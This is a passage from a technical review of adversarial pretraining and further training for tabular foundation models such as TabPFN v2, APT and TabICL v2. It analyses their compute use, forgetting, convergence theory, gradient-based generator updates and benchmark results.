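3. Turn the gaps into a distribution Q with the softmax formula.
4. Unfreeze the model. For each batch, draw 64 settings from Q, generate one table from each, and take a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss.
5. After a fixed amount of training, return to step 2. From the sixth round on, include the original model among the baselines.
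6. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Each search starts with an empty record, so the program keeps no list of the regions it has already repaired. Starting afresh works well when the model's weak regions have moved.

The loop could start from random weights, but Peroni and colleagues start from an already trained model so that it has less left to learn. An untrained model would also be weak almost everywhere, so the first searches would reveal little.

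### Compute and data

Both versions use a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 64 tables. RTFM runs for 30 rounds. RAD-TFM runs for 5 rounds on genomics, 10 on engineering and healthcare, and 30 on TabArena and two other general benchmarks, TabPertNet and PMLB.

Each round of RAD-TFM takes about an hour on one A100 graphics processor (GPU), according to Peroni and colleagues, so the longest runs take about 30 GPU-hours. The searches in a full run also need roughly 140 CPU cores for six hours. By comparison, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* reports that pretraining TabPFN v2 took two weeks on eight GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours, though those GPUs were an older and slower type.

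It is less clear how many tables the model trains on. For RTFM, Peroni and colleagues report 3,000 training steps per round, a batch size of 64 and 30 rounds. In their pseudocode each step uses a full batch, which gives

$$3{,}000 \times 64 \times 30 = 5{,}760{,}000 \text{ tables.}$$

Yet they put the total at 90,000 tables, which is 3,000 × 30. For RAD-TFM, they report 1,000 to 3,000 tables per round and at most 90,000 per run. The simplest explanation is that RTFM's 3,000 "steps" are 3,000 tables, or about 47 batches.

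| Meaning of "3,000 steps" | Updates per round | Tables in 30 rounds | Share of pretraining tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tables | 47 | 90,000 | 0.07% |
| 3,000 batches | 3,000 | 5,760,000 | 4.4% |

The last column uses the pretraining total in the TabPFN v2 paper, about 130 million tables (2,000,000 steps with 64 tables each). The RTFM paper gives a total of just over 9 million, by which 90,000 tables would be 1% of pretraining. The RAD-TFM paper corrects this to less than 0.1%.

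The running time leaves some doubt about the smaller figure. Pretraining processed about 48,000 tables per GPU-hour, and at that speed 3,000 tables would take four minutes. A round takes an hour, of which the search takes perhaps 12 minutes. Slow table generation, frequent tests on real data or a larger number of training tables could account for the rest of the hour. Peroni and colleagues did not release their code with the paper, so outsiders cannot easily check. The figure of 90,000 is still more likely, because the RAD-TFM paper explicitly gives it as a number of generated tables.

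### Forgetting

Training on one region can make the model worse in another that it had already mastered. The clearest sign is a positive value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p(\Phi;\theta)}\left[L(W;\phi)-L(W_0;\phi)\right],$$

which compares the current model with the original one on the same tables.

Peroni and colleagues report indirect evidence of forgetting in RTFM. After round 5, they added the original model to the baselines, and the largest estimated gap from each search was larger than before for a few rounds. They conclude that the early training had probably made the model worse in some regions.

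However, the estimate can rise even if the model has forgotten nothing. Suppose the model still has its original weights, and its loss is 0.2 above that of the best conventional baseline on one table and 0.1 below it on another. The average gap is 0.05. When the original model is added to the baselines, the gap on the second table becomes zero, because the model ties with its own copy, and the average doubles to 0.10. This effect is probably small at settings where the model does worse than the baselines on nearly every table, and those are the settings most likely to have the largest gaps. The plot is therefore reasonable but weak evidence of forgetting. Comparing the model's loss directly with the original model's would show whether it had forgotten anything, but Peroni and colleagues do not report this comparison.

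If each round has only 47 updates, the model had received about 234 small updates by the end of round 5. That could be enough to do much damage. In another experiment, Peroni and colleagues trained TabPFN v2 on real tables, and its mean AUC on TabArena fell by 0.084 after 10,000 tables, or about 156 updates. They do not give the learning rate for that experiment.

### Cycling and overfitting

If the model forgets one region while learning another, the loop can keep returning to the same few regions without lowering the worst gap. This cycling can be recognized when a region's gap falls while the model trains on it, rises while the model trains elsewhere, and falls again when the loop returns to that region.

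The list of worst settings in RTFM contains one possible case of forgetting. The settings from rounds 3 and 20 both have the largest random network, 200 columns, two classes, the identity activation function and no missing values. They differ only in the input distribution and in the shares of categorical and ordered columns. The model may have improved in this region and then forgotten it, or the gap may have been there all along while other settings ranked higher. The list gives only the settings, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

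A stronger pattern is that one region, the smallest random network, comes to dominate the list. It accounts for two of the first ten worst settings and 14 of the remaining 19. If training were closing the gap there, other regions should have replaced it. The model may be learning too slowly, or training may be unable to close the estimated gap, for instance because a different baseline wins on each table. In either case, much of the later training is on small tables, with uncertain benefit.

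That concentration also increases the risk of overfitting to one region. When this happens, the loss falls on new tables from the favoured region but rises on tables from the rest of P. Testing only at the settings in Q would miss this.

To detect all these problems, the program could keep a fixed set of test tables from P and from each round's worst setting. Running seven baselines on 20 tables from each of 30 worst settings takes 4,200 fits, less than a third as many as one search. The baselines do not change, so the program can store their losses and rerun only the current model after each round.

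### Gains on generated data only

Training can also shrink the gap everywhere in the generator's range without benefiting users. When this happens, the gap falls on new generated tables while accuracy on real validation data stays flat. RAD-TFM's currency experiment may be an example, since training with the original generators left AUC on the real tables almost unchanged. However, Peroni and colleagues do not report whether the gap on generated tables fell during that run, so training may have failed to reduce the gap there too.

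### When to stop

Peroni and colleagues describe RTFM as running until its objective converges, but their experiments use a fixed number of rounds. Convergence would be hard to recognise from the search results. Q changes every round, so the average gap under Q is taken over different tables each time, and adding the original model to the baselines changes how the gap is calculated. Noise would also keep the largest of 100 estimates above zero even if every true gap were zero.

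Real data give a more useful signal. The table shows how RAD-TFM changed the mean AUC of TabPFN v2 as the number of training tables grew.

| Benchmark | 500 tables | 10,000 tables | 30,000-table run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | +0.0005 | +0.0028 | +0.0040 |
| PMLB | +0.0019 | +0.0030 | +0.0030 |
| TabPertNet | +0.0031 | +0.0105 | +0.0166 |

On PMLB, the improvement had levelled off by 10,000 tables, so the later rounds seem to have added nothing. Results on the other two benchmarks were still improving. The last column may be too favourable, because Peroni and colleagues report a selected checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each 30,000-table run instead of the final model. They do not explain how they selected it, and if they used the test results, the column partly reflects luck.

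A sounder rule would be to hold out some real datasets for validation, stop when the score on them has not improved for several rounds, and keep the best checkpoint. Peroni and colleagues held out validation datasets for RTFM but do not describe how they used them.

### What theory guarantees

Mathematicians have proved that similar loops converge, but under conditions that RTFM and RAD-TFM do not meet. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, study a learner that faces m fixed loss functions, each between 0 and 1. In round t, the adversary gives function i a weight $q_{t,i}$ that grows exponentially with its total loss over all earlier rounds. The learner then finds a model $W_t$ whose weighted loss is at most α times the lowest possible, where α = 1 means exact training. After T rounds,

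$$\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_i(W_t) \;\le\; \alpha\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}}, \qquad \tau = \min_W\max_i L_i(W).$$

The proof has two parts. A standard result on exponential weights shows that the adversary does almost as well as if it had put all its weight on the worst function from the start:

$$\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_i(W_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_i q_{t,i}L_i(W_t) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}}.$$

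In each round, the learner's weighted loss is at most ατ, because a weighted average cannot exceed the worst case:

$$\sum_i q_{t,i}L_i(W_t) \;\le\; \alpha\min_W\sum_i q_{t,i}L_i(W) \;\le\; \alpha\tau.$$

Combining the two gives the result. It holds even when the losses are not convex in the model's weights, as long as the learner can solve each training problem nearly optimally.

The guarantee applies to a model chosen at random from all T, and the last model may be poor. In the earlier toy example with gaps (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², w jumped between 1 and −1, but their average, 0, is the best possible weight. When the losses are convex in the weights, as they are here, averaging the weights of all T models gives a single model with the same guarantee.

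Basing the adversary's choice on all past rounds can also stop the oscillation. In the example, suppose each setting's share of the training tables is proportional to exp(G/4), where G is the sum of its gaps over all past rounds. Starting from w = 1, exact training gives w = −0.46, −0.26, −0.14 and −0.07 in the next four rounds. The worst gap falls from 4 to 1.14, close to its minimum of 1.

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so averaging the weights may produce a bad model. Chen and colleagues show that finding a single model with the guarantee is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. For cross-entropy, however, averaging the models' predicted probabilities preserves the guarantee. If two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label, their average loss is 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5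 has a loss of 0.69. Averaging predictions after a 30-round run would require storing 30 models and running all of them for every prediction.

Even then, the bound would guarantee little about a run of that length. With 100 settings and 30 rounds, the error term is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3,700 rounds, or five months at one hour per round. The bound covers the worst case, so real training may converge much faster.

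*Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) proves a related result for continuous parameters. The result also requires a learner that can find a nearly optimal predictor for any distribution the adversary chooses, and an adversary that can nearly maximise a total over all past rounds. Pretraining a network like TabPFN on a distribution of generators approximately finds such a predictor, but this took two weeks for TabPFN v2. Updating the previous weights only a few dozen times may leave the network far from the optimum.

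RTFM and RAD-TFM also base Q on the latest search alone, replace the list of settings every round and keep a single model. Neither theorem covers this procedure, and Peroni and colleagues do not prove that it converges, so the support for the loop comes from experiments.

### Remedies for forgetting and cycling

Adding the original model to the baselines helps the search find regions where training has made the model worse. This takes little compute, since the program only has to run the frozen copy on each table. But it only helps detect regions where the model has fallen below the original, so it would miss an improvement gained in round 6 and lost in round 10. Both RTFM and RAD-TFM use this baseline, but Peroni and colleagues report no comparison with and without it.

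Replay means continuing to train on regions from earlier rounds. It needs little storage, because the generator can produce new tables from a saved list of settings. The program could reserve a fifth of each batch for old settings, or carry their gaps forward as Chen and colleagues do with past losses. Neither RTFM nor RAD-TFM uses replay, so its value here is untested.

Mixing in tables from the original pretraining distribution would protect the model's performance in regions that the search never visits. Outsiders cannot do this exactly for TabPFN v2, because its generator is not public, but they could use a similar generator. RAD-TFM's limit on the distance between Q and P has a partly similar effect, although P describes the target field and may leave out much of what the model originally learned. Developers already mix data sources in training without an adversary. *FTFM* (2026), for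 example, describes a tabular model whose later training stages use equal proportions of real and generated tables, though the paper does not present the mixture as a way to prevent forgetting.

A small learning rate limits how much each round can change the model. The rate in RTFM and RAD-TFM is 10 to 50 times lower than the rates TabPFN v2's developers tried for pretraining. Peroni and colleagues report results for only this rate, so it is unclear how much forgetting it prevents or whether it also slows improvement in weak regions.

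## Updating the generator by gradient ascent

If the generator is differentiable, an adversary can calculate which small changes to it would raise the model's loss, instead of trying whole settings as a black-box search does. Wu and Bergman used this approach to train the Adversarially Pre-trained Transformer (APT), a tabular foundation model presented at ICML 2025. Their adversary adjusts the weights of the random networks that produce the tables, so it changes φ, not θ.

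APT copies most of its design from the first version of TabPFN, including the random generators and the learning rate. Pretraining starts from scratch and uses 6.4 million tables in batches of 64, which makes 100,000 updates. One in eight generators is adversarial, so a batch has about eight adversarial tables and 56 ordinary ones. The ordinary tables probably protect the model against forgetting.

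### One backward pass for both sides

Once the program has drawn the random noise for a table, each cell $x_{ij}$ depends only on the generating network's weights φ. If ℓ is the model's cross-entropy loss on the table, the part of the gradient that passes through the columns is

$$\nabla_\phi \ell = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}\, \nabla_\phi x_{ij}.$$

Training already requires a backward pass, which starts at the loss and works back through the model to find the gradient for its weights W. To obtain the generator's gradient as well, the program continues the same pass through the table and into the generating network. It then moves the two sets of weights in opposite directions:

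$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha \nabla_W \ell, \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \beta \nabla_\phi \ell.$$

In APT, the model's learning rate α is 0.0001 and the generator's learning rate β is 0.1, a thousand times higher.

For a toy example, suppose the generator has one weight, φ = 2, and produces the cell x = φε from the noise value ε = 0.5, so x = 1. The label is positive, and the model gives it the probability 1/(1 + e^(−Wx)), which is 0.731 when W = 1. The gradient is −0.269 for W and −0.134 for φ. The model therefore increases W, which makes it more confident in the correct label. The generator reduces φ, which moves x towards zero, where the model can only answer 0.5. (In APT this particular change would have little effect, because the program rescales every column.)

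The generator and the model can share a backward pass because they use the same loss with opposite signs. APT's adversary maximises the raw loss, so it needs no baselines. An adversary that maximised the optimality gap would also need the gradient of the best baseline's loss, which boosted trees do not provide.

Earlier researchers used a shared backward pass to train image classifiers against altered pictures. Wu and Bergman note that this can cause "catastrophic overfitting", in which a classifier resists the attack used in training but fails against stronger ones. They do not test the finished APT model against new adversarial generators, so their results show how well it predicts on real data but not whether its worst-case performance improved.

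### Passing gradients through categories

The gradient through a categorical column is zero almost everywhere, because TabPFN's generator makes these columns by dividing a neuron's values into intervals, and a small change in the value usually leaves the category unchanged.

Soft discretization adds a small slope within each interval. If x lies between the cut points $c_k$ and $c_{k+1}$, its new value is

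$$x^{\text{cat}} = \pi(k) + \tau \log\left(1 + \frac{x - c_k}{c_{k+1} - c_k}\right),$$

where π assigns the category numbers in random order and τ, the temperature, is 0.01. The second term rises from 0 to 0.01 × log 2 ≈ 0.007 across the interval, so the values stay very close to whole numbers. For example, if category 4 covers the interval from 0 to 1, a neuron value of 0.5 becomes 4.004. The derivative at that point is 0.01/1.5 ≈ 0.007, which is small but lets the gradient through.

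This gradient describes movement only within an interval, not into the next one. If the neighbouring category is number 1, a value that crosses the boundary drops from about 4.007 to 1, even though the slope was positive. Wu and Bergman regard this as an advantage, because the adversary cannot aim for a particular category and so explores more. It also makes the updates for categorical columns partly a random search.

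The Gumbel-Softmax method would have been an alternative. It uses a separate neuron for each category and makes a smoothed random choice among them, but using several neurons per categorical column gave significantly worse results in early experiments.

Wu and Bergman describe soft discretization only for the columns. Classification labels are also categories, and cross-entropy has no derivative with respect to the index of the correct class, so the adversary's gradient may omit φ's effect on the labels. Regression does not have this problem because its labels are continuous.

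### Resetting the generators

Since raw loss is highest where nothing can predict the label, gradient ascent could destroy the relationship between the columns and the label.

To prevent this, the program replaces the adversarial generators with new random networks every 2,000 gradient steps, which divides pretraining into about 50 periods. Each reset also draws new numbers of columns and classes, which gradient ascent cannot change.

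Wu and Bergman tested whether the relationship between columns and labels disappeared in tables with two columns. It did not: the mean correlation was 0.311 ± 0.026 for adversarial generators and 0.268 ± 0.013 for ordinary ones. They suggest that the frequent resets and the high learning rate are part of the reason. The two ranges nearly overlap, so the results are only weak evidence that the adversary strengthened the correlation.

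The check is limited because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. A label that depends on the square of a column can be perfectly predictable from that column and still have zero correlation with it. Tables with many columns might also behave differently. A more direct test would be to fit a few standard predictors to the adversarial tables and see whether they beat a constant guess.

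The adversary changed the data. Wu and Bergman generated collections of 2,000 two-dimensional datasets and compared the distributions of their points. The KL divergence was 0.134 ± 0.141 between two ordinary collections and 0.813 ± 0.072 between an ordinary and an adversarial one, a difference far outside the reported spread. Datasets that were unusual but all alike could also produce a high divergence, but the plots show the adversarial points spread more widely than the ordinary ones.

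Neither measurement shows that the adversarial tables were harder for the model, and Wu and Bergman do not report its loss on them. They also do not compare gradient ascent with random changes to φ of the same size. With such a high learning rate, random changes might produce much of the same variety. If they improved the model as much, the benefit would come from more varied data rather than from targeting the model's weaknesses.

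### Separating the adversary from the new output layer

APT also differs from TabPFN in its last layer. TabPFN's has one output per class, so its developers must fix the maximum number of classes before training. APT replaces this layer with a "mixture block", which can handle any number of classes. The block weights each labelled row by its relevance to the row being predicted, drops many of the rows, and adds up the weights for each class. An APT model trained on at most ten classes matched a version with the old layer, trained on up to 26, on three of four datasets with more than ten classes. On the fourth, its AUC was 0.939, against 0.970 for the version with the old layer.

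The main test used 35 classification datasets with up to 2,000 rows from OpenML-CC18, a public benchmark. APT had a mean AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.913 for a TabPFN model that Wu and Bergman pretrained themselves for up to 26 classes. This comparison combines the effects of the adversary and the new layer. The ablation, which tests the two changes separately, gives a clearer picture:

| Test | With adversary | Without adversary | Do the ranges overlap? |
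|---|---|---|---|
| Small classification datasets, old layer (AUC) | 0.917 ± 0.005 | 0.913 ± 0.003 | Yes |
| Small classification datasets, mixture block (AUC) | 0.921 ± 0.003 | 0.914 ± 0.004 | They meet at 0.918 |
| All classification datasets, old layer (AUC) | 0.917 ± 0.005 | 0.914 ± 0.005 | Yes |
| All classification datasets, mixture block (AUC) | 0.918 ± 0.006 | 0.914 ± 0.005 | Yes |
| Small regression datasets (squared error) | 0.344 ± 0.068 | 0.412 ± 0.077 | Yes |
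| All regression datasets (squared error) | 0.306 ± 0.023 | 0.340 ± 0.025 | Yes |

On the small classification datasets, the adversary contributes 0.004 of the total gain of 0.008 if we add it first, and 0.007 if we add it after the mixture block. The mean is better with the adversary in every comparison, but the difference is never clearly outside the spread.

The adversary may have an effect even though the ranges overlap. The spread is the standard deviation across splits of the real data into training and test rows, and a difficult split probably lowers both models' scores. The difference between the two scores may therefore vary less than either score, but Wu and Bergman do not report how much it varies.

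Ranks and win counts separate the models more clearly. With the old layer, adversarial training improved the average rank among the four versions from 2.49 ± 0.16 to 2.09 ± 0.06 on the small classification datasets. Of the 35 regression datasets, the adversarially trained model won an average of 28.6 and TabPFN won 6.4, with a spread of 1.4 for each. The regression result is the strongest evidence in the paper that adversarial training helps, because the regression models do not use the mixture block and so differ only in the adversary.

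All these spreads exclude random variation from pretraining. Two networks pretrained with different random seeds would also perform somewhat differently on real data, and measuring that difference would require repeating the pretraining.

The average gain in classification also depends heavily on two datasets. AUC rose from 0.812 to 0.901 on CNAE-9, which contains word counts from business descriptions, and from 0.552 to 0.617 on a dataset of dress sales. These two datasets contribute 56% of APT's total gain over TabPFN, and without them the mean difference falls from 0.008 to 0.004. To three decimal places, APT did better than TabPFN on 18 of the 35 datasets, worse on seven and equally well on ten. A sign test, which ignores the ties and the size of each difference, gives a p-value of about 0.04. This slightly overstates the evidence because several of the datasets are closely related, including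 six that describe handwritten digits from the same collection.

Neither of the two large gains brought APT close to the best method. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 0.998 on CNAE-9, and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, scored 0.685 on the dress data. CNAE-9 has more than 800 columns, but APT and TabPFN received only 100 of them, so better training data could not have closed the whole gap on that dataset.

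### Gradient ascent or black-box search

Gradient ascent takes much less compute per update. The program needs no separate search or baselines, and the tables it uses to update the adversary also train the model. However, APT does not show how little compute gradient ascent could use to improve a finished model, because Wu and Bergman applied gradient ascent throughout pretraining, whereas Peroni and colleagues improved a model that someone else had trained.

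The two methods also differ in the data they can generate. A network with five layers of 64 neurons has more than 16,000 connections between them. A black-box search could hardly explore that many weights in one hundred trials, whereas one gradient gives a direction for all of them. Gradient ascent can therefore find combinations of weights that random generators almost never produce. However, it cannot add a column or change the activation function. If a model is weak on tables with five categorical columns, a black-box search can generate more of them, but APT's adversary generates them only after a reset happens to select that number of columns.

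Peroni and colleagues describe APT as a narrower version of their idea because it adjusts the weights of only one class of causal model. APT is narrower in its choice of generator, but within that class its adversary has more freedom than theirs, which chooses a setting while the weights are drawn at random.

A black-box search also gives results that are easier to understand, such as a number of columns or a share of missing values. Gradient ascent outputs thousands of weights, and a slightly different starting network could lead to completely different ones. Developers could still generate tables with these weights and describe the tables with summary statistics, but they would have to work out which properties make the tables difficult.

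The most serious restriction is that the generator must be differentiable. Random neural networks meet this requirement, but decision trees do not, because their predictions jump at each threshold. The best generator in Bouadi and colleagues' experiments combines neural networks with trees and can choose the columns by clustering the variables. A gradient-based adversary would have to keep the trees and the choice of columns fixed and adjust only the rest of the generator.

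A black-box search could choose the number and type of columns, and gradient ascent could then adjust the weights of generators drawn from that setting. To avoid unpredictable labels, the adversary could maximise the model's loss minus that of another tabular foundation model with frozen weights. Both losses are differentiable, so gradient ascent could still be used. Neither Wu and Bergman nor Peroni and colleagues have tried this.

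### Work since APT

No direct successor to APT seems to have appeared in 2026. Peroni and colleagues cite APT in the RAD-TFM paper but leave it out of their experiments, and they write that all competitive public models have trained on fixed priors. Developers of newer models have mostly tried to improve the generator by hand. *Xiaomi-TabLDM*, for instance, describes a generator with 12 classes of random function. Bouadi and colleagues make their tables harder during training, but on a schedule that does not depend on the model's errors.

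It is therefore unclear whether gradient ascent would still help a current model. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the first TabPFN, APT's starting point, was limited to 1,000 rows and 100 numerical columns, while the second version accepts 10,000 rows and 500 columns of mixed types. The series has since reached *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Newer generators may already supply much of the variety that the adversary added to the original one.

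Wu and Bergman expect their method to combine easily with other advances. Anyone can test this, because their code and trained models are in a public repository, *Adversarially Pre-trained Transformer* (Wu and Bergman, 2025), and Qu and colleagues have released the generator for TabICLv2. A useful experiment would pretrain the same network on that generator three times: without an adversary, with gradient ascent on the generator's differentiable parts, and with random changes of the same size.

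## Results on real tabular benchmarks

Peroni and colleagues tested RTFM and RAD-TFM on real classification datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In both cases, they compared the further-trained TabPFN v2 with the original model and with the five kinds of conventional predictor used as baselines in the search.

The main measure is normalized AUC, which rescales the scores on each dataset so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table also gives the average gain in raw AUC. For RTFM, this gain is calculated from the rounded scores listed for each dataset.

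| Version | Benchmark | Datasets | Normalized AUC before | Normalized AUC after | Gain in raw AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | TabPertNet | 74 | 0.748 | 0.817 | about 0.010 |
| RTFM | TabArena | 21 | 0.903 | 0.930 | 0.0015 |
| RAD-TFM | TabPertNet | 70 | 0.731 | 0.849 | 0.0166 |
| RAD-TFM | TabArena | 21 | 0.883 | 0.942 | 0.0040 |
| RAD-TFM | PMLB | 91 | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.0030 |
| RAD-TFM | Engineering | 20 | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.0020 |
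| RAD-TFM | Genomics | 11 | 0.880 | 0.909 | 0.0037 |
| RAD-TFM | Healthcare | 31 | 0.870 | 0.897 | 0.0035 |

The average rose on every benchmark, but the normalized gains are 6 to 18 times as large as the raw ones.

### Why the normalized gains look larger

If a model has AUC $A$ on a dataset, and the worst and best models in the comparison have $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$, its normalized AUC is

$$\frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}.$$

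The denominator is small when all the models do about equally well, so a tiny raw gain can become a large normalized one. This happens in the RAD-TFM results on two TabArena datasets, one of DNA sequences and one of complications after heart attacks.

| Dataset | Worst and best AUC | Original TabPFN | RAD-TFM | Raw gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.988, 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
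| Heart attacks | 0.625, 0.722 | 0.625 | 0.643 | 0.018 | 0.19 |

The raw AUC gain on the heart-attack data is 18 times the gain on the other dataset, but the normalized gain is less than twice as large. Averaged over the two datasets, AUC rises by 0.0095 and normalized AUC by 0.14.

Normalizing keeps a few datasets with widely spread scores from dominating the average, but it also makes the result depend on which other models are in the comparison. Without the small neural network, which came last on the DNA data, the worst score there would be 0.992 and the normalized gain would be 0.17 instead of 0.10.

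Peroni and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract reports a maximum improvement of 11%. The full paper gives the figure as 10.8 percentage points, RAD-TFM's lead over CatBoost in normalized AUC on TabPertNet. On the same benchmark, RAD-TFM's raw AUC was 0.017 higher than the original TabPFN's.

### Significance and a few influential datasets

Peroni and colleagues compared the models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. RTFM's p-value against the original TabPFN was 0.0023 on TabPertNet and 0.010 on TabArena. RAD-TFM was significantly better than every other model on TabPertNet, TabArena and Engineering. On PMLB, it fell just short of significance against a fine-tuned TabPFN, with a p-value of 0.06. The improvements on Genomics and Healthcare were not significant.

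The reported p-values from the Friedman test are as low as 10⁻⁴³. This tests only the hypothesis that all the models are equally good, and the poor results of logistic regression and the small neural network would be enough to reject it.

Both tests assume that the datasets are independent, but some are near copies. In TabPertNet, two bank-loan datasets with different names have identical scores for every version of TabPFN. The benchmark also includes five samples of one airline dataset and four of an electricity-price dataset. So the true p-values are probably somewhat higher.

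A more serious concern is that five of the 70 TabPertNet datasets account for 83% of RAD-TFM's total raw gain there. Without them, the average gain falls from 0.017 to 0.003. The original TabPFN also had very different scores on these five datasets in the two papers:

| Dataset | Original TabPFN, RTFM paper | Original TabPFN, RAD-TFM paper | After RAD-TFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| analcatdata_marketing | 0.663 | 0.360 | 0.663 |
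| Employee Satisfaction | 0.538 | 0.433 | 0.655 |
| pm10 | 0.591 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| arsenic-male-bladder | 0.991 | 0.600 | 0.744 |
| quake | 0.504 | 0.432 | 0.521 |

On four of the five datasets, the original model's AUC in the RAD-TFM paper is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Different test rows may explain some of the changes, but probably not those on the marketing and pm10 data, where logistic regression had the same AUC in both papers (0.383 on marketing and 0.404 on pm10). Peroni and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

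Small test sets make such swings more likely. The marketing scores are consistent with a test set that has only 175 positive-negative pairs of rows, as 5 positives and 35 negatives would give. With those numbers, moving one positive row from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise AUC by 0.2.

The eye-movement dataset raises a similar doubt. In the RTFM results, TabPFN scored well below CatBoost on it, one of TabPFN's clearest weaknesses, and RTFM raised TabPFN's score only from 0.650 to 0.652. In the RAD-TFM paper, the original TabPFN scored 0.746 and CatBoost 0.690, so TabPFN was already ahead before any extra training. RAD-TFM then lowered TabPFN's score to 0.714.

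There is still evidence of a small, fairly common improvement. RAD-TFM raised AUC on about 35 of the TabPertNet datasets and lowered it on about 15. On TabArena, the average gain of 0.0040 has a standard error of about 0.0017 across datasets.

### The reference distribution and the adversary

Peroni and colleagues also trained two models to separate the effects of the fitted reference distribution P and the adversary. One was trained on tables from P without an adversary, and the other with the adversary but without the fitted P. The table gives each version's gain in mean raw AUC over the original TabPFN.

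| Benchmark | P alone | Adversary alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPertNet | +0.0074 | +0.0094 | +0.0166 |
| TabArena | +0.0013 | +0.0018 | +0.0040 |
| PMLB | +0.0033 | +0.0021 | +0.0030 |
| Engineering | +0.0001 | −0.0016 | +0.0020 |
| Genomics | +0.0024 | +0.0004 | +0.0037 |
| Healthcare | +0.0021 | +0.0023 | +0.0035 |
| All datasets | +0.0039 | +0.0038 | +0.0071 |

Across all datasets, the mean AUC was 0.8780 for the original model, 0.8819 with P alone, 0.8818 with the adversary alone and 0.8851 with both. Peroni and colleagues describe the effects as roughly additive on average, but they are not additive on individual benchmarks. On PMLB, the gain from both changes together is 0.0023 less than the sum of their separate effects, and on Engineering it is 0.0035 more. These differences are about as large as the effects themselves.

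The adversary alone lowered mean AUC on Engineering by 0.0016, possibly because most of the training was on tables unlike engineering data. Without a fitted P, RTFM's adversary often chose tables with only five or six columns, far fewer than the 65 in RAD-TFM's top setting for Engineering. But Engineering has only 20 datasets, so a drop of 0.032 on one of them would be enough to produce this average. Peroni and colleagues do not list this model's score on each dataset.

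Comparing the last column with P alone shows what the adversary adds once P is in place. The difference over all datasets is 0.0032, but most of it comes from TabPertNet. On the other five benchmarks together, the adversary adds about 0.0008, and on PMLB it makes the result slightly worse. Peroni and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. They do test the adversary alone against the original model and get a one-sided p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test, which also allows for the adversary making results worse, would give about 0.056.

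The experiment also lacks a control model trained on the same number of tables generated from random settings. Some of the improvement with the adversary alone might come from more training, or from kinds of table that TabPFN's original generator did not produce, so it is unclear how much comes from targeting weak regions.

### Fine-tuning on real data

A simpler way to adapt a model to real tables is to train it on them. In their main comparison, Peroni and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN separately on the training rows of each dataset for ten passes. Fine-tuning raised normalized AUC on TabArena from 0.883 to 0.922, still below the 0.942 for RAD-TFM. It made almost no difference on the other five benchmarks.

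They also fine-tuned TabPFN on all the real datasets of a benchmark together, with the same batch size and number of updates as RAD-TFM. At 30,000 tables, RAD-TFM had gained 0.0040 on TabArena, while the fine-tuned model had lost 0.0844.

This comparison greatly overstates RAD-TFM's advantage. RAD-TFM's figure comes from a selected checkpoint, whereas the fine-tuning figure comes from the end of the run, long after the model had started getting worse. After 500 tables, the fine-tuned model was 0.0011 better than the original. With that checkpoint, RAD-TFM's lead would have been at most 0.0029 instead of 0.0884. On TabPertNet, the best gain from fine-tuning was at least 0.0019, compared with 0.0166 for RAD-TFM.

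The collapse is unsurprising because TabArena has only 21 datasets in this test, so a run of 30,000 tables uses each one about 1,400 times and the model can memorise them. RAD-TFM generates new tables for every batch, and its continued gains on TabArena and TabPertNet support the narrower conclusion that a generator allows longer training when real data are scarce.

A larger collection of real tables may avoid the problem. Real-TabPFN, which is TabPFN trained further on curated real datasets, improved on the original, but Peroni and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

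### A second model: TabICL v2

Peroni and colleagues applied the same procedure to TabICL v2, which has a different architecture, so the experiment tests whether the method works for more than one kind of network. The table gives normalized AUC.

| Benchmark | Original TabICL v2 | Fine-tuned | RAD-TFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| TabPertNet | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.779 |
| PMLB | 0.892 | 0.911 | 0.924 |
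| All three | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.868 |

RAD-TFM did best on all three benchmarks. Its improvement over the original has a one-sided p-value of 0.032. Its lead over fine-tuning is 0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.043, so the data are also compatible with no advantage.

The researchers ran all the foundation models without ensembling, which usually means averaging predictions over several shuffled copies of a table. This matters particularly for TabICL v2 because its predictions depend on the order of the columns. TabICL v2's developers rely on such ensembles to reduce the effect, according to *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model built from TabICL v2. The extra training might partly be correcting errors that ensembling would have removed anyway, so the gain could be smaller in normal use.

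### Evidence about the worst case

All the results so far are averages, but the objective concerns the settings where the model is weakest. The closest evidence for those settings is how much scores vary across datasets. With RAD-TFM, the standard deviation of TabPFN's normalized AUC fell from 0.345 to 0.215 on TabPertNet, from 0.223 to 0.178 on TabArena and from 0.210 to 0.188 on PMLB.

Some of this fall is automatic, because scores that cannot exceed 1 have less room to vary as their mean approaches 1. For a mean of m, the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. On TabPertNet, the observed spread fell from 78% to 60% of that maximum, so it shrank proportionally more than the maximum did. On TabArena, that share rose from 69% to 76%, so the lower spread there may reflect only the higher average.

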